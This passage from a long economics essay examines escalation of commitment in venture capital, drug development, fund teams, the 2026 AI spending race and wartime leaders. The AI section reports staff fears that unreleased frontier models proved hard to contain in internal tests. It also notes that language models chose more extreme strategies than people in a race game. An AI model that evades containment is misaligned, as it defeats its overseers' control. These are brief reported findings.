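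*Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*, by Devigne, Manigart and Wright, describes what investors risk by refusing to join a new funding round. Under "pay-to-play" contract terms, their stake may shrink disproportionately or they may lose their rights. They may also get a reputation for abandoning companies, and then hear about fewer good deals.

Suppose a firm is asked to invest another $2 million that will be worth only $1 million, but refusing would cut the value of its existing stake from $4 million to $1 million. It loses $1 million by paying and $3 million by refusing, so it should pay. This is not a sunk-cost error, because the penalty lies in the future. The syndicate as a whole may still be wasting its money, because its members keep one another in by threatening this penalty. The Nottingham contest groups, whose members fined teammates for spending too little,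 worked in much the same way, but here the fines are written into the contracts and the people paying are professionals.

Devigne and colleagues then compared investors under different amounts of this pressure, tracking 1,060 investors in 684 technology companies in seven European countries. Domestic investors tended to keep funding failing companies, while foreign ones ended their failing investments efficiently. Foreign firms with a local office did as well as those that invested from headquarters. Devigne and colleagues suspect this is because the office needed approval from an international committee whose members had never become friends with the entrepreneur.

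This is one of the few field results in favour of committees, but it does not come from observing committees at work. Foreign investors also choose different companies, often at a later stage, and tend to leave the leading role to a local firm. They may have less to lose locally by walking away. An investor who knows a company well may also see promise that a foreign investor can't.

The last possibility is hard to dismiss, since in this business it is hard to tell when a company is failing. *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), also by Guler, found that a firm's experience and its distance from the company explained differences in how firms handled unsuccessful companies, but not successful ones, which suggests that failure takes more skill to recognise than success.

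### Drugs, oil wells and the option of quitting

Drug development has a similar structure, with several stages of trials and a chance to stop after each. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, and compared large, established companies with small ones that had never brought a drug to market. The small companies were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second. Their drugs did much worse in the second phase, and fewer went on to the third phase or won approval.

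The pattern was stronger among small companies with a lot of cash, so a shortage of money can't explain it. Guedj and Scharfstein think the managers were reluctant to drop the only promising drug they had. Stopping may mean closing a company that has one product, while a manager at a large company can move to the next project. This is the problem of the leader who bears part of the cost. The small companies may also have been more optimistic, as people who start a company around one drug tend to be. Neither explanation requires past spending to have influenced the managers.

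Some professionals do the opposite of escalating. In *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) gave petroleum geologists a hypothetical exploration project with one or more dry wells already drilled. The more dry wells there were, the less willing the geologists were to pay for another, and the less likely they thought it was to find oil. Each dry well added to both the money spent and the evidence against the project, and the geologists responded more strongly to the evidence.

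They were right to react this way. Suppose a field has an even chance of containing oil, and a well in a field with oil finds it 40 per cent of the time. The first well has a 20 per cent chance of success. After one dry well the chance for the next is 15 per cent, after two it is about 11 per cent, and after four it is less than 5. Geologists learn to treat a dry well as evidence about the next one, but Staw's students had no such rule for turning five bad years at Consumer Products into a forecast. I suspect this difference in how people could interpret bad results explains more of the disagreement between studies than any difference between students and professionals, though nobody has tested that directly.

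The effect also does not always appear when people invest for themselves. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) had people make a first investment and then decide whether to invest more to continue. They did not find the standard sunk-cost bias.

### Teams and individuals holding losing shares

Hardly any of these studies compare a group with an individual facing the same decision. The best field evidence for that comparison comes from investment funds, because some are run by one manager and others by a team, and their holdings are on record.

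Researchers have studied investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained and keep shares that have lost, which is called the disposition effect. It is closely related to escalation because the investor stays in a losing investment. But keeping a share doesn't require putting in more money, and the owner can usually sell at any time for a known price.

Professional managers are less prone to the disposition effect than amateurs. Cici (2012), in *The Prevalence of the Disposition Effect in Mutual Funds' Trades*, found that American share funds on average prefer to sell their losers, which can save tax. A substantial minority preferred to sell their winners, and funds run by teams were more prone to this. Patel and Sarkissian have since shown, in *To Group or Not to Group*, that some of the databases used to compare team-run funds with those run by one person record a fund's managers inaccurately,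 so older results should be read with some caution.

Dorn and Yadav (2024), in *Vanity in Teams*, used the more accurate data and asked who in the team had bought the share. They studied 2,090 American funds from 1998 to 2018, when the share of funds run by teams rose from 47 to 76 per cent. If one manager buys a share at $70, a colleague joins the fund later, and the price falls to $55, selling means the first manager must admit a mistake in front of somebody who had no part in it.

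Teams were 2.9 percentage points more likely to sell a winner than a loser when only some of the members had been there for the purchase. This is a noticeable gap, since funds sell all or part of about a third of their positions in any one period. With stricter controls it fell to 1.7 points. The gap was only 0.5 points for shares that the whole team had bought, and slightly negative for managers working alone. The losers that teams kept went on to do about 1 per cent a year worse than similar shares, but they were a small part of most funds, so they cost a fund as a whole around 0.08 per cent a year.

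Further checks fit the idea that people were saving face. The gap was larger when the person who had bought the share was senior to the rest of the team, and when everyone in the team would have counted it as a loser. It shrank in the quarter before a new member arrived, as if managers wanted to clear out losing shares first. Dorn and Yadav found much less support for groupthink, since teams that had worked together for longer were no worse.

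Dorn and Yadav inferred responsibility from who was working at the fund at the time, and can't know who argued for the purchase. Funds that hire an extra manager may also be changing in other ways, although the result survived when they compared different shares held by the same team in the same period. If the result is right, attachment to a decision depends on how people came to share it, which the usual distinction between groups and individuals misses. Sharing a decision from the start produced little attachment, in line with Whyte's experiment on diffusion of responsibility, while adding a colleague after somebody had already made the decision produced more. Dorn and Yadav also cite Jin and Scherbina, who found that new managers who replace the old ones readily sell the losing shares they inherit.

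Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether groups show a stronger disposition effect than individuals. In *The disposition effect in team investment decisions* (Rau, 2015), teams of two hardly ever sold at a loss and showed a stronger effect than people investing alone, especially if they reported a lot of regret. *Risk Aversion, the Disposition Effect, and Group Decision Making* (Prates, da Costa and Dorow, 2017) made a similar comparison with 174 students and found a weaker effect in groups of two or three. Data on investment clubs, in which amateurs pool their savings, could help settle the question. The best-known study of these clubs, by Barber and Odean (2000), found that the average club earned less than the market, but that doesn't show whether clubs hold on to losing investments.

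Teams do seem to be better at forecasting. Investors tend to expect recent returns to continue. In *Do Teams Alleviate or Exacerbate the Extrapolation Bias in the Stock Market?*, Barahona, Cassella and Jansen (2026) studied this bias in fund managers who worked both alone and in teams. The same people showed 75 per cent less of it when they were in a team. In a second paper, which adds randomised experiments, Barahona and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the most biased member choosing to have less influence on the team's decision.

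A committee may therefore be a good remedy when a project continues because somebody is too optimistic, since the optimist may be willing to defer to colleagues. It may be a poor remedy when somebody would be embarrassed to stop, because having colleagues present gives the person who bought the share at $70 more reason to argue for keeping it.

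## Leaders of AI companies and the spending race

The leaders of AI companies have no market price for the data centres they are building, so they can't see a loss the way a fund manager can when a share falls from $70 to $55. They are also in a race, so the right amount to spend depends partly on what their rivals do next. To judge whether these leaders are escalating, it helps to know how closely their race resembles the contests that economists have studied.

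### What the companies are spending

The five biggest spenders planned to put up to $828 billion into data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's parent company Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, expected to spend up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on these investments than their operations brought in.

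The companies raised their spending forecasts during the year. In February, Amazon had planned to spend $200 billion, according to Invezz's *Inside Big Tech's $700B AI spend in 2026* (2026). Alphabet raised its forecast from $175–185 billion to $180–190 billion in the spring, as CoStar reported, and later to $195–205 billion. Meta raised its forecast from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion in April, according to Fortune (2026).

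Much of the money is borrowed. *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's filings also list $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031. When a company signs a lease it can't cancel, the money is in effect already sunk, even though the company pays it later. Some of the spending in 2027 and beyond will therefore follow from contracts signed earlier, and paying those bills won't be evidence of escalation.

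### Do the losers pay?

An AI company that spends a billion dollars training a model nobody wants is much like the losing bidder in a dollar auction. But most of the $828 billion pays for buildings and machines, which a company can use for something else.

Executives have argued for years that they would find other good uses for any surplus data centres. Axios reported this argument in *Tech's AI message to Wall Street* (2024). In late 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that in the worst case Meta would slow construction and "grow into what we build", according to Gizmodo.

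Suppose two companies are in a war of attrition over a prize worth v, and each can recover or reuse a share r of whatever it spends, whether it wins or loses. Each period then costs a company c(1 − r) instead of c. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side quits with probability c(1 − r)/v per period, and the two sides together spend v/(1 − r) on average. If the prize is worth 100 and they can reuse half of what they spend, on average they spend 200, keep assets worth 100 and lose 100, the same amount they would have lost if nothing had been reusable. Total spending therefore overstates the waste, and a race for reusable assets should last longer.

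Nobody knows what r is for AI. Chips lose value as better ones appear, and the analyst Thomas Monteiro, quoted by Wheatley, expected depreciation to add to the pressure on Alphabet's profits. The resale value also depends on why a company quits. A rival that has pulled ahead may want to buy its chips, but if customers want AI less than everyone hoped, the other possible buyers will be trying to sell too.

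Some companies also own part of their competitors. Alphabet holds stakes in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in SpaceX. If Ben, the lower bidder in the dollar auction, were entitled to a tenth of Ana's winnings, quitting would bring him 10 cents of her dollar, so winning would be worth only 90 cents more to him than losing. Another bid would then be worth making only if the chance that she would stop were at least 11 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. Such stakes reduce the incentive to keep going, but not by much unless they are large.

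### One prize or many?

The formal theory of AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. This level is the chance of avoiding a disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

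Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader stays in front only if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which gives s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5 it can maintain 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. The danger is greatest when the race is close, and it falls as losing becomes less painful.

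The same quantity appears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of rivalry between states, as the size of the winner's advantage, W, which ranges from 0 to 1. A player that loses safely gets 1 − W. In a war of attrition, the two sides fight only over the difference between winning and losing, so on average they spend a total of W × v, where v is the value of the prize. For a prize of 100, they spend 100 on average if the winner takes everything, but only 20 if the loser still gets 80.

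So the case for expecting ruinous spending depends heavily on W, and there is a good argument that W is well below 1 for companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all sell AI services, and customers can switch between them. Apple agreed in January 2026 to build its next models on Google's Gemini, so a company can fall behind and still buy what the leaders make. The counterargument is that an AI good enough to do AI research could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as a key issue and suggests that fear of it alone could drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

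Dividing the prize does not remove the waste, though. Suppose two companies split a market worth 100 in proportion to what they spend. A company that spends x against a rival's y then earns 100 × x/(x + y) − x, the same as its expected profit in a lottery contest, so each spends 25. Sylwestrzak's groups didn't spend less when they divided the prize either. Companies spend less when their shares depend less strongly on spending. If shares were proportional to the square roots of spending, each company would spend 12.5 instead of 25.

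The companies' spending may also enlarge the market, which neither the dollar auction nor the lottery contest allows for. A data centre that serves new customers creates value, even if it also takes customers from a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides a company's reasons to hurry into impatience for profits, the share of any disaster that would fall on others, and the contest with rivals. Only the contest resembles a dollar auction. The paper also summarises a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and others, in which dividing the same resources among more companies moves more of them towards speed.

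### What rivals can see, and who would stop first

Bidders in a dollar auction hear every bid. AI companies can read their rivals' spending forecasts every quarter, but they also compete on capabilities, which a company can keep private. A version of Claude that Anthropic had not released produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and OpenAI also has unreleased models that are far ahead of its public ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which rivals see a company's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before anyone responds and makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down.

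*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how competing companies decide when to stop. In the model, two companies advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster that ends both companies' earnings rises as the leader advances, and it ends only when both have stopped.

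Suppose one more month of work would raise a company's profits by 3 per cent if its rival stood still, but by only 1 per cent if the rival kept pace. If the risk of disaster is 2 per cent a month, both companies would be better off if both stopped, but each has a reason to continue as long as it assumes its rival will stand still. Fudenberg and Koh proved that if each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the monthly risk equals the 3 per cent gain. At that point, a company that stops knows the other will follow.

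This reasoning can fail if each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped. With a very long delay, the model has equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, so the race becomes a war of attrition. Doubt about whether the rival is reasonable makes things worse, and if trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

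None of this requires a sunk-cost error, because the companies in the model ignore past spending. The model has only two companies and leaves out the cost of research, so it describes excessive risk better than excessive spending. It does fit what some leaders have said. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one.

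An experiment suggests that being behind matters too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 people played companies that repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice always earned more in the current round. The company with more progress at the end won a prize of 100 points, but faced a risk of a setback that grew with its unsafe choices. People often chose unsafe development, even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, and falling behind made them more likely to choose it. The dollar auction is similar, because the bidder who is behind has to act. In the experiment, however, losers kept what they had earned, so it was not an all-pay contest, and every player acted alone. Language models given a version of the same game chose more extreme strategies than people, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

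Budgets also differ between the companies. Zuckerberg has said that Meta is "not at risk of going out of business", while smaller AI labs could run out of cash if funding dries up (Republic World, 2025). In one version of the model by Dekel and colleagues, the bidder with the smaller budget gives up at once. Smaller AI companies have instead raised money from outside, sometimes from rivals with larger budgets, so nobody knows exactly where their limits are.

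### Companies that stopped

Some companies have already pulled back from the spending race. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build its own models, and in March 2024 its chief executive and most of its staff moved to Microsoft. General Motors stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it, saying that expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. Meta announced a very large model called Behemoth in April 2025 but then postponed its release, while a new Meta laboratory started work on other models.

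These cases suggest that some companies can quit the race. They fit a war of attrition in which the weaker side leaves first. The robotaxi was one of General Motors' many projects, like a single drug at one of the large companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study. The people at Inflection could take their skills to a competitor, which made leaving easier for them than for their investors. Meta's decision is different if it has dropped Behemoth for good, because it gave up a model but stayed in the race.

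### Too little or too much

Leaders of the largest companies have mostly defended their spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater". In September 2025, Zuckerberg said in an interview covered by Fortune (2025) that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate. But he said Meta would be badly placed if superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, arrived in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five.

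The argument is easy to write down. Suppose building fast wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and building slowly loses L if it comes early, which has probability p. Building fast is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × 200.

If L is $1 trillion, p needs to be above 17 per cent, and if L is $2 trillion, 9 per cent is enough. The calculation doesn't include money already spent, so this is not a sunk-cost argument.

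The argument does resemble the reasoning of the lower bidder in a dollar auction, who can justify one more bid at any price. If p and L stay the same, the argument that justified $200 billion last year will justify another $200 billion next year. Under this argument, the spending ends only if p or L changes, and the executives rarely say what would make them lower their estimate of either. Most of L may also be business that a rival would win, so the argument can be right for Meta and still lead the companies as a group to build too much.

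A second argument for the spending is that customers are waiting for the capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in February 2026 that its cloud business was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. Pichai said that spring that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had had more computing power. This argument has better evidence than the one about superintelligence because the companies report the revenue, but executives asking investors for patience have good reason to emphasize unmet demand.

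### How the companies reacted to bad news

Investors had begun to worry before the autumn. In July, Alphabet's shares fell about 6 per cent in early trading after it raised its forecast, according to Calcalist. Revell (2026) reported in *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* that seven large technology companies lost $787 billion of market value in one day that month.

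On 28 October, Alphabet announced quarterly profits of $26.2 billion, down from $35.0 billion a year earlier, although revenue had grown by 25 per cent. Its shares fell more than 9 per cent in after-hours trading. The company kept its forecast for 2026 and repeated its plan to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. That week, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value in one day. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had each signalled that they would keep spending. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Meta had raised the lower end of its spending forecast by $5 billion.

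Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion. But according to the Russian-language ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), it did so because smaller cloud companies that supply it with computing power were late, so the cut hardly reflects a change of mind.

Worse falls followed. On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Voters had rejected data centres in local ballots two days earlier. Later that month the Nasdaq fell 10 per cent in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost over $4 trillion (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). On 4 December the Nasdaq fell nearly 2 per cent, and Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, fell 7.36 per cent. *AI Revenue Questions Accompany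 Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that investors doubted AI companies could earn enough to cover their commitments.

The large companies gave their forecasts before the November falls, and they normally report again in late January and February. Their refusal to cut spending in October was therefore a response to a poor week on the stock market and one company's weak results. We can infer little from it about how they will respond to the much larger losses since then.

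A fall in share prices is also an ambiguous signal about a project. Croucher attributes the November fall partly to interest rates, with the American government paying close to 5 per cent to borrow for ten years, and to a scandal at Nvidia that briefly left it without its chief executive. Higher interest rates can make a new data centre unprofitable even if nothing about AI has changed. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and will earn $24 billion a year for five years. At 4 per cent interest, those earnings are worth about $107 billion today, so the company should build it. At 7 per cent, they are worth about $98 billion, so it shouldn't. But if it has already spent $60 billion and needs only $40 billion more, it should finish at either rate. After a rise in interest rates like this, a sensible company would continue its half-built data centres and start fewer new ones.

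### Who decides

Meta is the clearest example of a company controlled by its leader. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes with roughly an eighth of the shares, so neither the board nor other shareholders can overrule him for long. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run the company but together hold about half the votes. Musk has long controlled SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling owner, and their boards can replace the chief executive.

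If founder control made escalation worse, we might expect founder-controlled companies to have raised their forecasts most in 2026. The table shows the three companies that have comparable figures from early and late in the year.

| Company | Who holds the final say | Top of 2026 forecast, early in the year | Top of forecast, October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Its founder, who is also chief executive | $135bn | $145bn | 7% |
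| Amazon | A board with no controlling owner above it | $200bn | $220bn | 10% |
| Alphabet | Two founders, with a hired chief executive | $185bn | $205bn | 11% |

Meta, the company with the most powerful founder, raised its spending forecast least, but its spending looks the boldest as a share of revenue. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports the company's third-quarter revenue. If revenue continued at that rate for a full year, spending of $145 billion would be about 56 per cent of it. The same calculation gives about 40 per cent for Alphabet. Three companies in different businesses can't show the effect of founder control, and either comparison could reflect chip prices or how much computing each company can rent to customers.

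The experiments and field studies give reasons to expect both more and less escalation at Meta. In the takeovers Guenzel studied, the sunk-cost effect weakened under a new chief executive, and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has no successor unless he chooses one. But he also bears more of the loss from his mistakes than a hired manager does. If a project loses $10 billion, his share of the loss is an eighth, or $1.25 billion, while a manager with a thousandth of the shares loses $10 million. A hired manager would therefore need much less in fame or bonuses to find a losing project attractive, as in the partial-cost calculation for leaders. However, Zuckerberg is also far richer, so the larger loss may not trouble him much.

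The boards at Amazon and Microsoft look more like small groups reviewing someone else's plan. In the experiments on failing projects, groups did best when members shared clear evidence against continuing, but a board that sees mainly the chief executive's figures may never see such evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to give outsiders some control. Anthropic set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a growing share of its directors, although it designed that arrangement before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business. The nearest parallel in the field evidence is the international committee of a foreign venture capital firm, which may have been readier to stop investing because it was distant from the entrepreneur. A trust might be readier to stop for the same reason. This prediction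 is weak, because a trust that appoints directors doesn't vote on each budget, and directors who displease a company's staff may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

AI companies that fund one another resemble a contribution group. Alphabet pays for its own models and also gains if Anthropic's succeed. Group members in the Nottingham experiment paid for gains that went to others, which suggests that these companies would spend heavily. Investors in an AI company may also face the pay-to-play terms that Devigne and colleagues described.

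### Staff who doubt the strongest models

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

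Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and some thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

People who speak anonymously to a reporter are not a random sample of the staff, so the report can't show how common these doubts are. The report does describe a group whose members disagree about something they can all see, which gives the group a chance to correct itself. In Kerr and colleagues' account, a member who is right persuades the rest only if everybody shares a standard for judging the answer. Engineers have no agreed test for whether a model is safe enough, as they do for whether a program runs, so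 the decision probably goes to the people with authority, who don't include the employees who doubt the models.

The dispute is about danger more than money, but sunk costs could still play a part. Suppose releasing a model would earn $5 billion and carry some chance of serious harm. The company should make the same decision whether that same model cost $1 billion or $10 billion to train. Executives who accept a risk after spending $10 billion that they would have refused after spending $1 billion are escalating their commitment. In practice, a more expensive model is usually more capable, and so more profitable and more dangerous, which makes this comparison hard for outsiders to make.

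### Escalation or a good bet?

This spending is escalation only if it is a losing course, and it isn't clear that it is. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that in November, analysts were trimming their forecasts of AI spending while the companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years. Google said its revenue from products built on generative AI had grown nearly 800 per cent in a year. Anthropic's share sale, the largest ever, drew investors who had no earlier decision to defend, though they could sell the next day if they changed their minds.

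Other evidence favours escalation, but less strongly. The companies raised their forecasts as their cash ran short and their debts grew, and the executives who made the first decisions are mostly still in charge. But an industry short of computing power would also have borrowed to build more. In 2024, before most of the money was spent, Pichai was already making his argument about investing too little, so he can't have invented it to justify the later spending. On present evidence, a bet that still looks good to each company explains the spending at least as well as escalation does. It may be a poor bet for all of them together, since part of what each hopes to win would come from the others.

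The most practical way to tell whether a company is following expected returns or escalating is to look at what it does with projects it hasn't started. If customer orders fall, a company following expected returns should cancel new sites first, while one that is escalating would protect them, especially where it has already lost the most. Alphabet's plan to spend more than $300 billion in 2027 will be an early test, although a company might also keep such a plan because it fears a rival.

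Internal documents would be better evidence than spending totals. A company that wrote down in 2025 what revenue it needed by 2027, and then lowered that figure when it missed it, would look much more like Staw's students than one that kept to its original figure. Researchers could also copy Guenzel's method. Chip and memory prices change for reasons unrelated to any one company, so two companies can pay different amounts for similar equipment. If the company that paid more is slower to retire the equipment or to give up the line of research it was bought for, the extra cost is probably the reason.

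## Governments in wars, prestige projects and the AI race

A company that keeps funding a losing project eventually runs short of lenders. A government can sustain a failing policy much longer because it can raise taxes and often pursues aims, such as security or prestige, that have no market price. Cabinets and war councils make many of these decisions, but they may not judge better than one person would.

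### Groups and individuals on foreign policy

Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne (2022) tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, the experiment that Zhu and colleagues later repeated with language models. They gave members of the public three foreign-policy problems to answer alone, in groups of equals or in groups with a leader. Each problem tested for one of three tendencies that can make people more warlike: to take bigger risks when a choice is about losses, to assume that a rival's harmful act was deliberate, and to think less of a proposal if it comes from an adversary.

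Groups showed all three biases about as strongly as individuals did, with or without a leader. Groups with more varied members did no better and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. The experiment could detect a difference in bias of about a third of a standard deviation between individuals and groups without a leader, so it is evidence against a large advantage for groups but doesn't rule out a small one. Similarly, in the Wuhan contest, randomly formed pairs were about as willing to fight as people playing alone.

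Participants had no earlier spending to defend in any of these problems. Only the first problem bears on escalation, because a leader whose war is going badly also faces a choice between losses. Kertzer made this connection in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), suggesting that Vladimir Putin might take more military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected, and that advisers would probably not restrain him. This extrapolates a long way from an online experiment, but the experiment does weaken the usual assumption that more advisers would help.

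Politicians may be more prone to escalation than the public. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of other citizens. The politicians escalated more when there were sunk costs, and they were also more attached to whichever policy the task presented as the status quo. The study doesn't show whether politics attracts people who tend to persist or teaches them to. Umphres's finding that audiences reward those who persist after an investment would fit either explanation.

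### Backing down in public

In the bluffing game of Kim and colleagues, each game ended within two moves, so the loss from backing down did not grow over time. In a real crisis, that loss may grow as the public watches its leader make demands. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, calls it an audience cost. In his model, two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the dispute becomes a political war of attrition.

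A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the disputed territory is worth v to a leader, and backing down after t weeks costs her a × t in public standing. If she stays in for another week, the rival gives up with probability q and she wins v. Otherwise, she can still back down, but it will cost her a more than it would have done today. She is indifferent between the two when

q × (v + a(t + 1)) = a, which gives q = a/(v + a(t + 1)).

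With v = 100 and a = 2, the rival's weekly chance of giving up falls from 2.0 per cent in the first week to 1.3 per cent after 25 weeks. Both sides therefore become less likely to stop as the crisis goes on. This looks like escalation of commitment, but neither leader cares about the past, and each keeps going to avoid a future penalty.

In this formula, each leader's quitting rate depends on the other's audience costs. If her audience costs rise by 5 a week and his by 2, he backs down in the first week with a probability of 4.8 per cent and she does so with a probability of 2.0 per cent. Fearon's main conclusion is that the side that answers to the stronger domestic audience, usually a democracy, is less likely to back down. The danger is that both sides pass the point where backing down is as bad as fighting. If war would mean a loss of 40 for her, she reaches that point after 20 weeks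 if her audience costs rise by 2 a week, but after only eight if they rise by 5.

Survey evidence supports the mechanism. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager (2011) estimated how much approval American presidents would lose by backing down after a threat, compared with their other options. In some circumstances, the estimated loss was so large that a president would prefer to fight a war he would not win.

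Historical evidence for audience costs is much weaker. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) found hardly any in crises after 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis. Publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader had kept her word. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for an empty threat. Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid bluffs that the public would punish severely, so the punishment rarely appears in the record. But leaders also seem to protect themselves by being vague. The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left it free to do very little. A leader who has made a vague threat can back down by saying that the rival's action was not the kind she had warned about, or that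 a limited response, such as an Olympic boycott, was what she had promised.

Public threats can trap a leader, and most leaders seem to know this and leave themselves a way out. The trap is more likely when the public was already eager to fight, the one situation in which Snyder and Borghard found some audience costs.

### Leaders with nothing left to lose

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, studied how citizens can control a leader who knows more about a foreign war than they do. If they can only punish her by removing her from office, the threat stops working once she is losing the war and expects them to remove her.

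Suppose that ending a war now would leave the country 20 units worse off and its leader certain to lose office. If she fights on for another year, there is a one in ten chance of a victory that leaves the country 30 units better off and a nine in ten chance of a defeat that leaves it 60 worse off. The country's expected loss from continuing is 51, which is 31 worse than stopping, but continuing gives the leader a one in ten chance of keeping her office. She is in the same position as the banker who lends more to a failing borrower to put off recognising the loss. If voters gave leaders who made a poor peace even a 15 per cent chance of staying in office, she would be more likely to keep hers by stopping.

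Not every leader faces this punishment. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco, 2011) classes leaders as "culpable" if they were in power when the war began or if they replaced a culpable leader with whom they had a political connection. Croco's data, described in *Understanding Leader Behavior*, cover 85 wars and 396 leaders. The public punished culpable leaders who lost but spared leaders who were not culpable. Culpable leaders also won better outcomes, which suggests that they fought harder or held out for more.

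Whyte cited Lyndon Johnson as a leader who escalated a war that others had begun. Under Croco's definition, Johnson is culpable because he had been his predecessor's vice-president. Richard Nixon is not culpable because he came from the other party, yet American troops stayed in Vietnam for four years after he took office. A leader can become attached to an inherited war, as Rice pointed out about politicians in general.

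Croco's results don't establish that culpable leaders waste more lives than others. New leaders often take power because a war is going badly, so they inherit the wars that were hardest to win. A government can also get a favourable outcome that was worth far less than the lives lost for it. In her dissertation, Alyssa Prorok extends the argument to civil wars and proposes that culpable leaders prolong wars they are losing in the hope of a turnaround.

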